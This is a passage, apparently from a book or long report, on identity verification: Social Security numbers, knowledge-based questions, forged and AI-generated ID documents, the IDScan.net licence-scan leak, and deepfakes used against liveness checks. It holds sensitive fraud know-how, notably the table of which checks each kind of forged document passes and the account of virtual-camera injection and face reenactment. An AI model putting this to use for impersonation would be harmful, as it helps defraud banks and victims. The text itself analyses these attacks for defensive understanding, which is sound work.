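Other institutions then adopted the number as a name for people because it was convenient. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it for any new system of numbering individuals. From 1946 to 1972 the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification, but in the 1960s the tax authority and the armed forces began using the number as their own label for people. From the 1970s banks had to collect it too, and credit bureaus used it to match loans to borrowers.

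The Social Security number probably became a proof of identity mainly because of the telephone; no law made it one. A clerk who could not see a customer had the customer's record on a screen, and the quickest test was to ask for something on it. Nearly every record included the number, and most customers could recite at least the last four digits. As more firms accepted the number as proof, it became more valuable to thieves. Officials therefore told people to keep it private, which made knowing it look like better evidence of identity. Yet Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, kept printing numbers based on it on members' cards until 2018.

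Todd Davis, the head of the American identity-protection company LifeLock, put his own Social Security number in the company's advertisements to show his confidence in the product. By 2010, reporters had found at least 13 cases of someone using his identity, including one in which a lender gave a stranger a $500 loan. The advertisements amounted to a dare, so Davis attracted more thieves than most people would, but they succeeded only because lenders and phone companies treated the number as proof of identity.

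### Questions about personal facts

Once firms began to suspect that thieves had the numbers, many added knowledge-based verification. In the older form, the customer chooses a question in advance, such as the name of a first pet or a favourite food. In a 2015 study of such questions, Bonneau and colleagues at Google found that a single guess at an English-speaking user's favourite food was right about 20 per cent of the time, and that 40 per cent of English-speaking American users could not recall their answers when they needed them.

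The newer form asks questions drawn from a credit bureau's files, such as which of several listed streets you have lived on or how much your monthly car payment is. Nobody has to set up the questions in advance, and a stolen wallet won't contain the answers. The method assumes that hardly anyone except the customer and the bureau knows the answers.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relied on this assumption in Get Transcript, a service opened in 2014 that let taxpayers download records of their past tax returns. To get in, a person supplied a name, Social Security number, date of birth, filing status and address, confirmed an email address, and then answered questions from the credit bureau Equifax. The records were useful to thieves because a false return claiming a refund is more convincing if it resembles the victim's earlier ones.

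In May 2015 the IRS announced that thieves had made about 200,000 attempts to get tax transcripts since February and that about half had succeeded. By February 2016, after searching further back, it had counted about 724,000 accounts that thieves might have reached, plus more than half a million failed attempts. The thieves used the public website and personal data they had got elsewhere, without breaking into the agency's computers. The IRS first estimated that they had used the transcripts to file fewer than 15,000 false returns and had collected less than $50 million.

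The commissioner, John Koskinen, told senators that about 22 per cent of genuine taxpayers could not answer their own questions, so the check passed about 78 per cent of them. On the final counts, it also passed roughly 56 per cent of thieves. Dividing the first pass rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, meaning that a pass should multiply the agency's odds that an applicant is genuine by about 1.4. An uninformative check would have a ratio of 1. If one applicant in a hundred was a thief, about seven in a thousand of those who passed would be thieves. These figures are rough, because some of the suspicious accesses may have been legitimate and some attempts failed before reaching the questions. Because of those early failures, the pass rate among thieves who reached the questions was higher than 56 per cent.

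The IRS closed the service in May 2015 and reopened it a year later, requiring a code sent to the user's phone. Meanwhile, it relied on similar questions for another tool, which let identity theft victims retrieve the PIN meant to protect their tax returns. Thieves got past those questions too, and the agency suspended the tool in March 2016.

Leaks weaken knowledge-based verification more than most other checks, because its questions come from the same kind of records that thieves steal. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax lost the Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of well over 100 million Americans. An old address also appears in property records and other companies' customer databases, and a thief needs only one of these sources. More obscure questions would be harder to research, but more genuine customers would fail them.

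NIST's current guidelines distinguish naming a person from proving who they are. At every assurance level, the data an identity service collects about an applicant must include a government identifier, such as a Social Security or passport number. The service uses the identifier for resolution, but may not use knowledge-based questions for verification. The 2017 revision allowed these questions as a weak form of verification if the applicant answered at least four correctly. The authentication volume also forbids services from prompting users for answers such as a first pet's name when they choose a password.

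### Hard cases

If a known identity number causes harm only when institutions accept it as proof of identity, a country whose institutions don't accept it could safely publish everyone's number. In Sweden, personal identity numbers are public unless the person has protection, and anyone may ask the tax agency for them. Most Swedes log in to their banks and to government services with an electronic ID, which a stranger can't do with the number alone. But for years some Swedish shops treated the numbers as proof even though they were public. They sold goods on credit to anyone who gave a creditworthy person's number and a delivery address, and the bills went to the person whose number it was. Sweden made the unlawful use of another person's identity a specific crime in 2016.

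Estonia treats its personal codes as public too, and its identity cards carry cryptographic keys like the one on Marta's phone. In 2021 a man in Tallinn who already had names and personal codes downloaded about 286,000 portraits from a state database by exploiting a fault in how the service checked requests. The portraits did not let him log in as anyone, but the case shows that a public number can do some harm even when it serves only as a name. An attacker can use it to request a particular person's record and to join records from different leaks more easily.

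Asking for other facts besides the identity number does little to protect a call centre if they all leaked together. Suppose, with invented figures, that it asks for the identity number, date of birth and address. Suppose also that a genuine customer gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and an impostor who has to find out each fact separately gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. The customer passes all three checks about 86 times in a hundred and the impostor once in a thousand. After a leak like Denmark's, the impostor has all three answers and passes nearly every time, more often than the customer. The call centre's records would look the same as before, with three correct answers for each caller. Asking for a fourth fact from the same register would not help, but calling back on the phone number already in the customer's file would still give some protection.

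Numbers whose digits carry meaning cause a different problem. A CPR number starts with the holder's date of birth, and its last digit is odd for men and even for women. Someone who knows Marta's birthday and sex has at most 5,000 numbers to try, and the rules linking the seventh digit to the century of birth exclude some of those. Any service that tells callers whether a guess is right will eventually confirm her number unless it limits how many guesses they can make. A structured number also reveals personal information when people use it only as a name. Every clerk who files a document under Marta's CPR number learns her birthday, which another firm may accept as proof of identity.

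The Danish leak illustrates how much the structure of identity numbers can help an attacker. Martin reports that the data protection agency described a very large number of automated searches for valid numbers. Eleven million entries would fill only about 2 per cent of the possible numbers, given some 130 years of birth dates and 10,000 possible endings for each date. The intruder's program found a person in roughly six lookups out of ten, so it can't have been guessing at random. Nobody has explained publicly how it narrowed the search.

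American Social Security numbers used to have a similar weakness. Until 2011 the first three digits depended on where the holder had applied, and the next two followed a known order. In 2009 Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon University predicted the first five digits from the place and date of birth. For people born after 1988, their first guess was right 44 per cent of the time. The last four digits, which call centres ask customers to say, were the hardest to predict. The Social Security Administration has assigned numbers at random since 2011, which makes new numbers harder to guess but does not protect numbers that have already leaked.

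### Whether a partial secret is better than none

A clinic might object that the CPR number still offers some protection even if some people have obtained it. Most people who would want to pose as one of its patients don't have the Danish file. The hacker told *Politiken* that he had no plans to sell or publish it, and if he keeps his word, very few copies may exist. Asking for the number takes a receptionist only a few seconds, and it would still stop a nosy former flatmate who phones for someone's test results.

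The clinic is right that the number still stops some impostors. But the numbers are meant to last a lifetime, so that protection will eventually end, and the clinic won't know when, because a thief who sells the file privately won't announce it. Asking for the number can also do harm. A receptionist who has just heard a correct number is less likely to notice that something else about the call is odd, and a clinic that believes it has a working check has less reason to pay for a better one. If the impostor succeeds, the clinic's notes will record that the patient identified herself, and she will have to persuade people that she didn't.

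The clinic can keep most of the benefit by using the number to find the right file and treating a wrong answer as a reason for caution, but not counting a right answer as evidence of identity. If it would not read out test results to a caller who had passed every other check but whose CPR number had been printed in the newspaper, it is still relying on the number as proof and needs another check in its place. A library that renews books over the phone can keep accepting the number alone, since an impostor gains very little by extending someone else's loan.

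## Forged documents and leaked document scans

An organisation that no longer accepts a recited identity number as proof usually asks for a picture of the document it appears on. Marta Novak's bank, for example, had her photograph both sides of her identity card. Its software had to check the card from those two images, and anyone with copies of them could have sent them too.

### What the software examines

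The software first identifies the document's country, type and version. It compares the layout, fonts and background pattern with a reference for that version, then compares the printed text with what the applicant typed. Passports and many identity cards also have a machine-readable zone, two or three lines of characters that repeat the holder's name, birth date and document number. A few of those characters are check digits, calculated from the others with a published formula. *Identity Document Verification (IDV) Reports*, a customer guide from the British checking company Thirdfort, describes comparing these lines with the rest of the document and warning when a picture is too poor to judge, such as a black-and-white scan or a photograph obscured by glare.

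The software also checks the picture for signs of editing. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, gives several examples in its draft certification rules, *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026): a wrong font, misaligned text, boxes around characters where the background pattern breaks off, and sudden colour changes in the portrait. Finally, the bank looks up the details in a register.

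A good generated image can pass most of these checks. Making the fields agree is easiest, because the forger only has to enter the same birth date everywhere. Check digits are designed to catch scanning mistakes, and anyone can calculate them. Matching the layout and fonts requires a close imitation of the real card. Checks for editing work best on altered pictures, since an entirely generated image has no boundary between old and new parts. It may still contain statistical traces that other software can detect.

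The ability to make a realistic image of a document does not help a forger pass a check against the government register or fake a document chip, which holds data that the issuer has signed. It helps somewhat with holograms, but these change as the card tilts, so a video tests them better than a still photograph does. The FIDO Alliance warns that checking software may never examine some of a card's security features, partly because a phone camera cannot see some of them in ordinary light.

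### Invented people, borrowed details and reused scans

Fraudsters can get an image of an identity card by inventing a person and generating a card for them, putting a real person's details on a generated card, or using a genuine scan of somebody else's card. Identity checks affect each method differently.

| Check | Invented person | Real details on a generated image | Genuine scan, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
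| Layout and fonts | Depends on the quality of the image | The same | Passes |
| Agreement between fields | Passes if the forger is careful | The same | Passes |
| Signs of editing or generation | May fail | May fail | Passes if nobody has altered it |
| Register lookup | Fails, unless the lookup tests only whether the number exists | Passes if the details are accurate and current | Passes, unless the issuer has cancelled the document and the lookup covers that |
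| Comparison with the applicant's face | Passes, since the forger chose the portrait | Passes with the forger's own portrait, unless the register supplies one | Fails, unless the forger can pass for the holder |

A fake ID for an invented person is good enough for a website that requires an image of a card but never looks it up, but a bank with access to a register should catch the fraud however good the image is.

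Leaked records remove that protection. Someone with an entry from the Danish or Latvian data could put a real name, number and address on a generated card next to their own photograph, and the card would pass a lookup that compares only text. The bank would then depend on its software to detect that the card was forged.

A genuine scan contains nothing false to detect, because the issuer designed the card and printed the details. The FIDO Alliance's draft counts an unedited scan of a genuine document as genuine, and it leaves the replay of stolen images out of scope for now. A product could therefore earn the certificate without showing that it can reject a stolen scan. However, the portrait on a stolen scan shows somebody other than the thief. If the thief replaces it, the scan becomes a tampered document and checks for editing are useful again. Otherwise, the thief has to get past face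 matching and liveness detection, or find a service that uses neither.

### Synthetic identities

A fraudster can also create a synthetic identity, an invented person built partly from real data, typically a genuine Social Security number with a made-up name and birth date. The usual aim is to get credit. A lender turns down the first application because the credit bureau has no file on the person, but the application can create one. After that, the fraudster repays small debts on time, sometimes for years, until lenders offer more credit, then uses it all and disappears without repaying.

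Children's Social Security numbers are well suited to synthetic identities because few parents check a child's credit history. In 2011 Richard Power of Carnegie Mellon University studied the records of about 42,000 American children whose families had enrolled them in an identity-protection service. Somebody else had used the Social Security numbers of 10.2 per cent of them. The children were not a random sample, so the national rate may be lower. Synthetic identities are hard to count because often no victim complains and the lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

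Since 2020 the Social Security Administration has let lenders check, with the customer's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and birth date belong together. A real number under a false name fails this check, but an impostor who has a victim's full details may pass. Lenders could once also estimate from a number's digits when the agency had issued it, and so notice that a supposed 40-year-old had a number from the previous year. This doesn't work for numbers issued since 2011, which the agency assigns at random.

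Criminals can combine real identity numbers from leaks with an AI-generated photo ID showing a face that belongs to nobody. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly in identity documents. It described criminals combining generated images with stolen or invented personal details.

### Generated documents since 2024

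In February 2024 the news site 404 Media described a website that sold pictures of identity documents for $15 each, made to look like snapshots of a card lying on a household surface. The journalists obtained a convincing image of a Californian driving licence with details they chose, and used another of the site's images to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. This single success doesn't show how often such images pass. The site claimed to use neural networks, though ordinary template-filling software could have produced much the same thing. A Ukrainian man pleaded guilty in New York in 2026 to running the site, which prosecutors said had sold more than 10,000 images.

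Image generators released in 2025 could legibly render small print, which earlier ones had garbled. That April a Polish investor, Borys Musielak, posted a replica of his own passport that he said a popular chatbot had made in five minutes. He argued that photo-based checks were obsolete. His post showed how good the replica looked, but not whether a bank would accept it. Later that year people in India posted Aadhaar and tax cards made with a new Google model. Google embeds an invisible watermark in its generated images, but this helps only checkers that look for it, and other companies' images don't carry it.

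The fall in price may matter more than the gain in quality. In the hypothetical example of remote account opening, where an average attempt brings in €10, a forger who pays $15 per picture would lose money.

People are not very good at spotting generated images. In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real or generated and were right about 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The study did not test identity documents, and a trained examiner would probably do better, but an examiner looking at a photograph cannot feel the card or tilt it under a lamp. There are few public tests of how well people spot generated documents, and FIDO Alliance's certification covers only automated checks.

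There is better evidence about detection software. *FantasyID* (2025), by Korshunov and colleagues at the Swiss research institute Idiap, describes a set of imitation identity cards. The researchers printed and photographed the cards, then altered faces and text in some of the photographs. They set several published detectors to wrongly flag about 10 per cent of the unaltered photographs, and the detectors missed roughly half of the altered ones. These were research programs for finding manipulated images, so commercial products trained on real documents may do better.

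### The Homeland Security tests

In an earlier round of tests on commercial products, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withheld the error rates for telling real documents from fakes, to avoid helping fraudsters. A DHS official, Arun Vemury, would say only that they were "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The type of document, the state that issued it and the phone that took the picture all affected accuracy.

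In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, DHS tested seven anonymised systems with genuine licences from Maryland and California and with forgeries that its investigators' laboratory helped supply. DHS set a minimum standard, or threshold, and a stricter goal for each error rate. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the threshold and four rejected too many genuine documents. One system rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of forgeries, more than the 10 per cent that NIST allows.

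Another system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents but accepted more than 10 per cent of forgeries. It was at least three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine licence, so a pass was evidence that the document was fake. A pass from the system with the 13.8 per cent rate multiplied the odds that a document was genuine by about seven, compared with about 1.4 for the tax agency's questions about personal facts.

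The best system, labelled DVS6, met the goal for false acceptances and the threshold for false rejections. Microblink (2026) announced that DVS6 was its product. Companies have reason to identify themselves only when they do well, so a bank may not learn whether it has bought one of the worst systems. The results also come from laboratory tests of two states' licences, and a system tuned for other documents might rank differently.

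The 2025 round of RIVR testing did not specifically target generated documents. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that DHS was adding them. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026), a later article by an outside contributor, describes the tests as independent measurements of error rates on smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit cards. Until DHS publishes results for generated documents, the 2025 figures are at best a rough guide to how well systems detect them. Generated images may be easier to detect than a skilled laboratory's forgeries, or they may be harder, because one forger can produce thousands of variations and keep the ones that pass.

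### The Nexus service and IDScan.net

On 31 August 2026 a source told the security journalist Brian Krebs about Nexus, a new service that its owner was advertising on a Russian-language crime forum, with Krebs's own Virginia driving licence as the free sample. His website, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), reported the next day that Nexus claimed to hold scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, along with more than 10 million identity cards, over 3 million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. The seller said the data came from a breach at "a major identity verification company" that had been going on for more than a year.

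Krebs tested the claim by searching with every field blank. The search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records, close to the 170 million people the seller had advertised for documents of all kinds. The number of licences on offer rose by nearly 400,000 in 24 hours. The page counts came from the seller's own website, which could have displayed any number, so Krebs also searched for people he knew.

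Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for them, and found records for nine. The file names contained a date and time, and all nine confirmed that they had travelled on or very close to those dates. Krebs first suspected airport security, but he had shown a passport at the airport that day, and two federal employees in the group had also used other identification there. They had shown their driving licences later, when they rented cars from Hertz. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk at the same time, and the times on their scans were seconds apart.

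Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher, had not rented a car. The scan of his licence dated from a trip to Las Vegas, where the only place he was sure had scanned it was a Planet13 marijuana dispensary. IDScan.net, a New Orleans company, had announced an exclusive deal with Planet13 in 2022 and listed Hertz among its customers. The Nexus records contained infrared and ultraviolet images, and IDScan.net's technology scans cards in both kinds of light, according to its documentation.

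TechSpot's *A dark-web service marketed 153 million driver's license scans* (2026) rightly points out that these matches did not prove where the data came from. The customer list was not fully reliable either, since Caesars Entertainment, which was on it, told Krebs that it had stopped using the company's product in February 2025. But the matching light images made a common source likely, and the company soon confirmed a breach.

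The FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation on 1 September, and Krebs learned of it on a conference call with half a dozen agents. He suspects the agents found out after he told a source that Nexus was selling an FBI assistant director's licence. Nexus disappeared from the dark web shortly after his article came out.

IDScan.net posted a notice on 4 September. *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver's licenses leak on dark web* (Markovic, 2026) quotes its original wording, that an outsider "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information. The Record noted that the notice gave no count and that the page was marked to keep search engines from listing it. Lawsuits had already begun, and *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) counted four proposed class actions by 7 September.

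The company updated its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) on 29 September. The company now says that an intruder had access to part of its cloud systems from 4 April to 2 September 2026, and that the breach affected only VeriScan, the platform where customers store their scans. It also says it knows of no misuse of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a shop having offered the scans for sale.

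The company's count is far below the seller's. In a filing to the Illinois attorney general on 17 September, it gave a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) also gives 13 million. The company did not explain how it reached the estimate and said it had not seen the full stolen set because access "required payment".

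Some of the difference could come from counting scans rather than people. IDScan.net says it performs more than 21 million verifications a month, so 153 million scans would take about seven months. To account for the whole difference, the average person would have to appear ten to twelve times, which is plausible for a regular dispensary customer but much less so for someone who rents a car twice a year.

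Krebs's search also makes the lower figure of 15 million people look doubtful. Americans hold roughly 240 million driving licences, so 15 million people would be about one holder in sixteen. Krebs looked for a dozen or so friends and relatives and found nine, when he should have found about one in a random group of that size. His group was not random, and some of them had travelled together, but if the lower figure were right, they would have had to be many times likelier than other Americans to be in the data. The true number of people is therefore probably well above 15 million, though it could be far below 153 million.

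The dates are easier to reconcile. Krebs's scan was from June 2025, and the company says the intruder got in ten months later, in April 2026. The intruder could have copied old scans as well as new ones, so the seller need not have been collecting them for a year. Either way, the company still held the scan long after Krebs returned the car. The jump of 400,000 records in a day is consistent with the theft of new scans, since the company's daily average is about 700,000, but the seller could also have been uploading older files in batches.

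IDScan.net hasn't said how the intruder got in. According to Whittaker, the company has since restricted access, including for client accounts, to its APIs, the interfaces other companies' software uses to request data. This suggests that the intruder may have used a customer's access, as intruders did in Denmark and Argentina.

### What the infrared and ultraviolet images are worth

Krebs's record contained six image files showing the front and back of his licence in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light. Some inks on a genuine card glow under ultraviolet light, and others vanish under infrared. Counter scanners can check for these patterns, which cheap copies usually lack.

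A forger of physical cards could learn from these images where the hidden patterns lie and how they should look to a scanner. But anyone with a genuine card and an ultraviolet lamp can already see the glowing patterns, which are mostly the same on every card of one design. The leak would save a forger from having to find a card from each state and province. It may help more with features that differ from card to card, such as a second portrait that appears only under special light. A large collection of these images could also be used to train an image generator or a forgery detector.

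A forger who has the images still needs the inks, the plastic and the printing equipment. The images are also of little use to someone applying for an account by phone, because a phone camera takes pictures in ordinary light. The ordinary scans of the front and back are the useful files for that kind of fraud, because they contain the portrait, the details and the exact appearance of a genuine card. Most companies that accept photographs of cards ask for nothing more from the document itself.

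### Whether checking feeds fraud

Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security company Cybera who also found his licence on Nexus, told Krebs that the leak had compromised what better identity checks depend on. His point suggests a feedback loop in which each check creates a copy of a document, copies leak, and leaked copies pass later checks. If each step holds, asking more people for their documents could eventually make documents less reliable as proof of identity.

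A doorman can check a birth date and hand back the card without keeping a copy. At venues that use IDScan.net, according to Whittaker, someone scans the card at the door, and the company stores the scan in its cloud and uses it in later checks. Caesars told Krebs that it had not authorised the company to retain data from its accounts, so a business and its supplier may disagree about whether copies should exist. European money-laundering rules require banks to keep copies of customers' identification for five years after the relationship ends.

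Copies of identity documents are known to leak, although most probably never do. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers may have obtained pictures of government documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* describes how AU10TIX, an Israeli identity verification company, left administrators' login details online for more than a year. A security researcher found them and gave 404 Media some data as proof. No one has shown that criminals copied AU10TIX's documents, so this is an exposure rather than a confirmed theft.

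A small risk at each company adds up. If each company that holds Marta's card has a chance *q* of leaking it in a given year, and *n* is the number of companies multiplied by the years each keeps it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To use invented figures, if *q* is 1 per cent and twenty companies each keep the card for five years, *n* is 100 and the chance is about 63 per cent. The formula holds only if the risks are independent. If all twenty companies use the same supplier, a leak is less likely but affects many more people.

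The weakest step is turning a leaked copy into a successful fraud. A service that accepts an uploaded file and doesn't check the face has little defence against a genuine scan. If the service requires a live photograph, the thief must print the scan or show it on a screen, and software can check, imperfectly, for signs of paper or pixels. Biometric Update mentions a 2025 research competition on detecting such copies, in which the task was still difficult. A face check adds another obstacle, and some people will have replaced their licences before a thief tries to use them. There is no good public figure for how often thieves succeed with stolen scans.

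The feedback also depends on organisations responding to fraud by collecting more documents. Some do, but much of the recent demand has another cause. Edwards blamed online ID schemes that require "countless providers" to ask for driving licences in the name of protecting children. Those requirements would keep producing copies even if document fraud stopped. A bank that responds to forged cards by reading the chip instead of photographing the card may also collect fewer images than before.

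## Faces, deepfakes and liveness detection

A thief who uploads a stolen scan of someone's identity card to a bank also has to submit a video of that person's face. Banks ask for the video because the applicant has to record it on the spot, so it can't have been in an earlier leak. This protection is weaker now that software can animate a still portrait, which lets the thief make the video on the spot too.

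### Two tests on one film

Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, write the remote face check as two functions. Let *x* be the portrait on the document, *V* the film and *v* a frame from it. Face matching, FV, compares the portrait with the frame and returns "verified" if they appear to show the same person. Liveness detection, LD, examines the whole film and returns "detected" if it appears to show a living person. The bank's rule is:

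accept if and only if FV(*x*, *v*) = verified and LD(*V*) = detected

Face matching and liveness detection each produce a score and compare it with a cut-off. Matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for two pictures of the same person, and returns "verified" when the lists are close enough. Liveness software scores the video for features such as natural movement and skin texture.

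The bank needs both tests because a thief could easily pass the face match with a printout of Marta's portrait, or the liveness test by filming himself. A good mask of Marta might pass both, but the thief would have to make a new one for every victim.

An impostor can use a deepfake made from Marta's portrait to try to pass both tests with little effort. The impostor gives the portrait to a generator, which produces new frames in real time. The frames look like the portrait, so FV returns "verified". The generator also copies the impostor's movements, so when the impostor turns their head at the bank's request, the video shows Marta turning hers, and LD returns "detected".

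Deepfakes can impersonate a victim in two main ways. Face swapping puts the victim's face on the impostor's moving head, which can leave a visible seam where the colours or textures don't match. Face reenactment animates the victim's own picture with the impostor's expressions. It uses only one person's face, so there is no identity mismatch to find, and detectors look instead for unnatural changes from frame to frame.

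Apart from the portrait, both functions in the rule use only *V*, which the applicant supplies. If a fake film were identical to a genuine one, no analysis of the film could tell them apart. Today's deepfakes aren't that good, so analysing the film still helps, but some of the defences below use evidence from other sources.

### Presentation and injection

In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a real camera something false, such as a printed photo, a video on another screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's signal with false video. On the web, impostors usually do this with a virtual camera, which is software that the browser treats as a camera but that passes on whatever video the user chooses (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, *Virtual camera detection*, 2025). The video can be a recording or the impostor's live webcam feed with the face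 swapped.

A photo held up to a phone is flat, and a screen has glare and a pattern of pixels. Injected video has none of these signs, so a detector trained to recognise paper and screens may miss it. Signs of injection are more likely to be in how the supposed camera behaves, or in whether the phone moved like one held in someone's hand.

### What a leaked portrait adds

When the Salvadoran portraits leaked, Biometric Update judged that they would probably not pass a liveness check by themselves. That is true of still pictures, but an animated portrait has a better chance. However, fraudsters could already find photographs of many people online, so the leak may not have made much difference.

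Leaked government ID photos probably did very little to make deepfakes easier to produce. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single public photo is enough for a live face swap on a consumer graphics card. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues had already got fake videos past commercial liveness-detection services using one picture of each victim. Anyone with a clear public profile photo was therefore exposed to these attacks even before a government register leaked.

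The leaked Salvadoran portraits, unlike profile photos, came with the identity numbers and other details that a bank looks up.

An identity register also includes people who have no public photographs, such as some older people and some who stay offline to hide from a violent former partner. The leak may have supplied the only photo of them a stranger could get, so it could expose them to deepfakes even if making one takes only a single photo.

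The official portrait may also be very similar or identical to the picture the bank uses for comparison. Marta's card may be eight years old, so her face may have changed since the portrait was taken, while a deepfake starts from the portrait itself. This advantage is probably small, since good matching software handles ordinary photos and ageing. A clear, front-facing picture might help more by improving the quality of the fake. Li and colleagues found that the victim's picture affected the results of reenactment more than those of face swapping.

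Finally, a large collection makes it easier for an impostor to find a lookalike. NIST's limit for accidental matches is one in 10,000, so one stranger's face could match about 500 of the five million Salvadoran portraits without a deepfake. Liveness detection would not help, because the impostor is a living person. The risk from lookalikes is also higher than overall false-match rates indicate. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* covers the matching part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rally, in which 16 systems compared selfies with documents. On the median system, impostors who were demographically similar to the victim matched 11 times as often as others, and only seven of the 16 systems kept such matches to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the five companies that met all the goals, reports 50 false matches in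 250,000 attempts by demographically similar impostors, or one in 5,000.

### How testers count errors

Liveness software can make two kinds of mistake, and the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a rate for each. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attacks that the software classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the proportion of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks.

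*Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) describes how the standard calculates the attack acceptance rate separately for each type of attack. An average over all types can hide a serious gap. If a laboratory tries 900 printed photos and 100 silicone masks on a system that stops every photo but only half the masks, the average attack acceptance rate is 5 per cent, yet a criminal with a mask gets in half the time. The standard also includes a rate for how often a false face matches its target, because an attack that passes liveness detection must also match the target to succeed.

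Lowering the rate at which software accepts attacks raises the rate at which it rejects genuine users, because both depend on the same cut-off. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) takes a common approach and reports how many attacks get through at a cut-off that should reject 1 per cent of genuine attempts. If a supplier advertises only one of the two rates, a bank cannot interpret it, since even software that rejects everyone would accept no attacks.

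ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks. Firc and colleagues use its error rates in their own tests but note that it does not cover injection through a virtual camera. A product can therefore do very well in an ISO test and still be vulnerable to injected video.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 fills much of this gap. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026), it defines methods and instruments for injection attacks and a way to evaluate defences against them, including tests with genuine users. ETSI TS 119 461, another European document, sets requirements for identity proofing by trust services, such as companies that issue electronic signatures. Its current version requires independent testing of injection detection under CEN/TS 18099. A bank comparing products would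 want results under both the ISO standard and the CEN specification.

### Analysing the film alone

Passive liveness detection analyses a photo or video without requiring the applicant to do anything. Active liveness detection requires an action, such as blinking or turning the head.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier round of DHS tests, which covered six active and 15 passive systems and involved 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On printed photos and screens, the median error rate was 2 per cent, but one system's was 88 per cent. The median active system accepted 85 per cent of genuine users, and the worst accepted 41 per cent. The median passive system accepted all of them, and the worst accepted 62 per cent.

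The next round, RIVR, covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to meet the minimum standard, but only one of the 12 stopped enough attacks, compared with three of the six active systems. The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3 per cent of attacks, rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average, about ten times as long as Paravision's.

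Paravision's passive liveness detection system did well, but the other 11 passive systems all fell short on attacks. The results show that passive detection need not be the weaker option, but they don't support the claim by Paravision's product chief that it no longer is.

These rates apply to the attacks that DHS tried, which Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* lists as high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks and "other techniques". Kimery reported that DHS was adding deepfakes to the tests only in September 2026. The figures are therefore good evidence about impostors who hold something up to a camera, but weak evidence about injected video.

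Passive analysis also depends on conditions that the bank doesn't control. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, ran a DHS-sponsored test of nine commercial passive systems with 634 paid volunteers and three models of smartphone. The volunteers were all genuine users, so the study measured only how often the systems wrongly rejected people. Each supplier had set its system to reject 1 per cent of genuine users.

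With office lighting and a member of staff guiding the volunteer, seven of the nine systems had rejection rates below 3 per cent on every phone. Four did when an app took the picture automatically, as a bank's app would, and only one did in dim light, at 20 lux or less. One system that made no errors in office light rejected 66 per cent of people in dim light on one of the phones. The researchers' statistical model estimates that a typical system with a 1.4 per cent rejection rate in the office would reject 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in dim light.

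Twenty lux is darker than most lit living rooms, so the dim test may be harsher than the conditions most applicants would face. The result for automatic capture is more worrying, because the light was good and automatic capture is the normal way to apply. Howard and colleagues also describe how fragile software can weaken security. Because nearly all applicants are genuine, the bank hears complaints about rejection long before it sees evidence of fraud. It may then loosen the cut-off, and the system will miss more attacks even in good light.

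Passive analysis is also weak because its detectors learn from examples. A detector trained on the flaws of older generators can miss fakes from a new one and may need retraining each time the tools improve.

### Asking for a movement

Random instructions help banks detect recordings. If a bank asks an applicant to look left and then open her mouth, an existing video of the victim is very unlikely to show those actions in that order. The instructions are less effective against a live deepfake generator, which copies the impostor's movements as they happen.

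Li and colleagues found in 2022 that random instructions did little to stop deepfakes. They tested the cloud-based face checks of six suppliers that sold to other companies and were chosen for their large shares of the Chinese market. They made fakes from a single picture of each victim, using six published methods, and tried them against four kinds of check: a still image, a silent video, a video in which the user reads out random digits, and a video in which the user performs requested actions.

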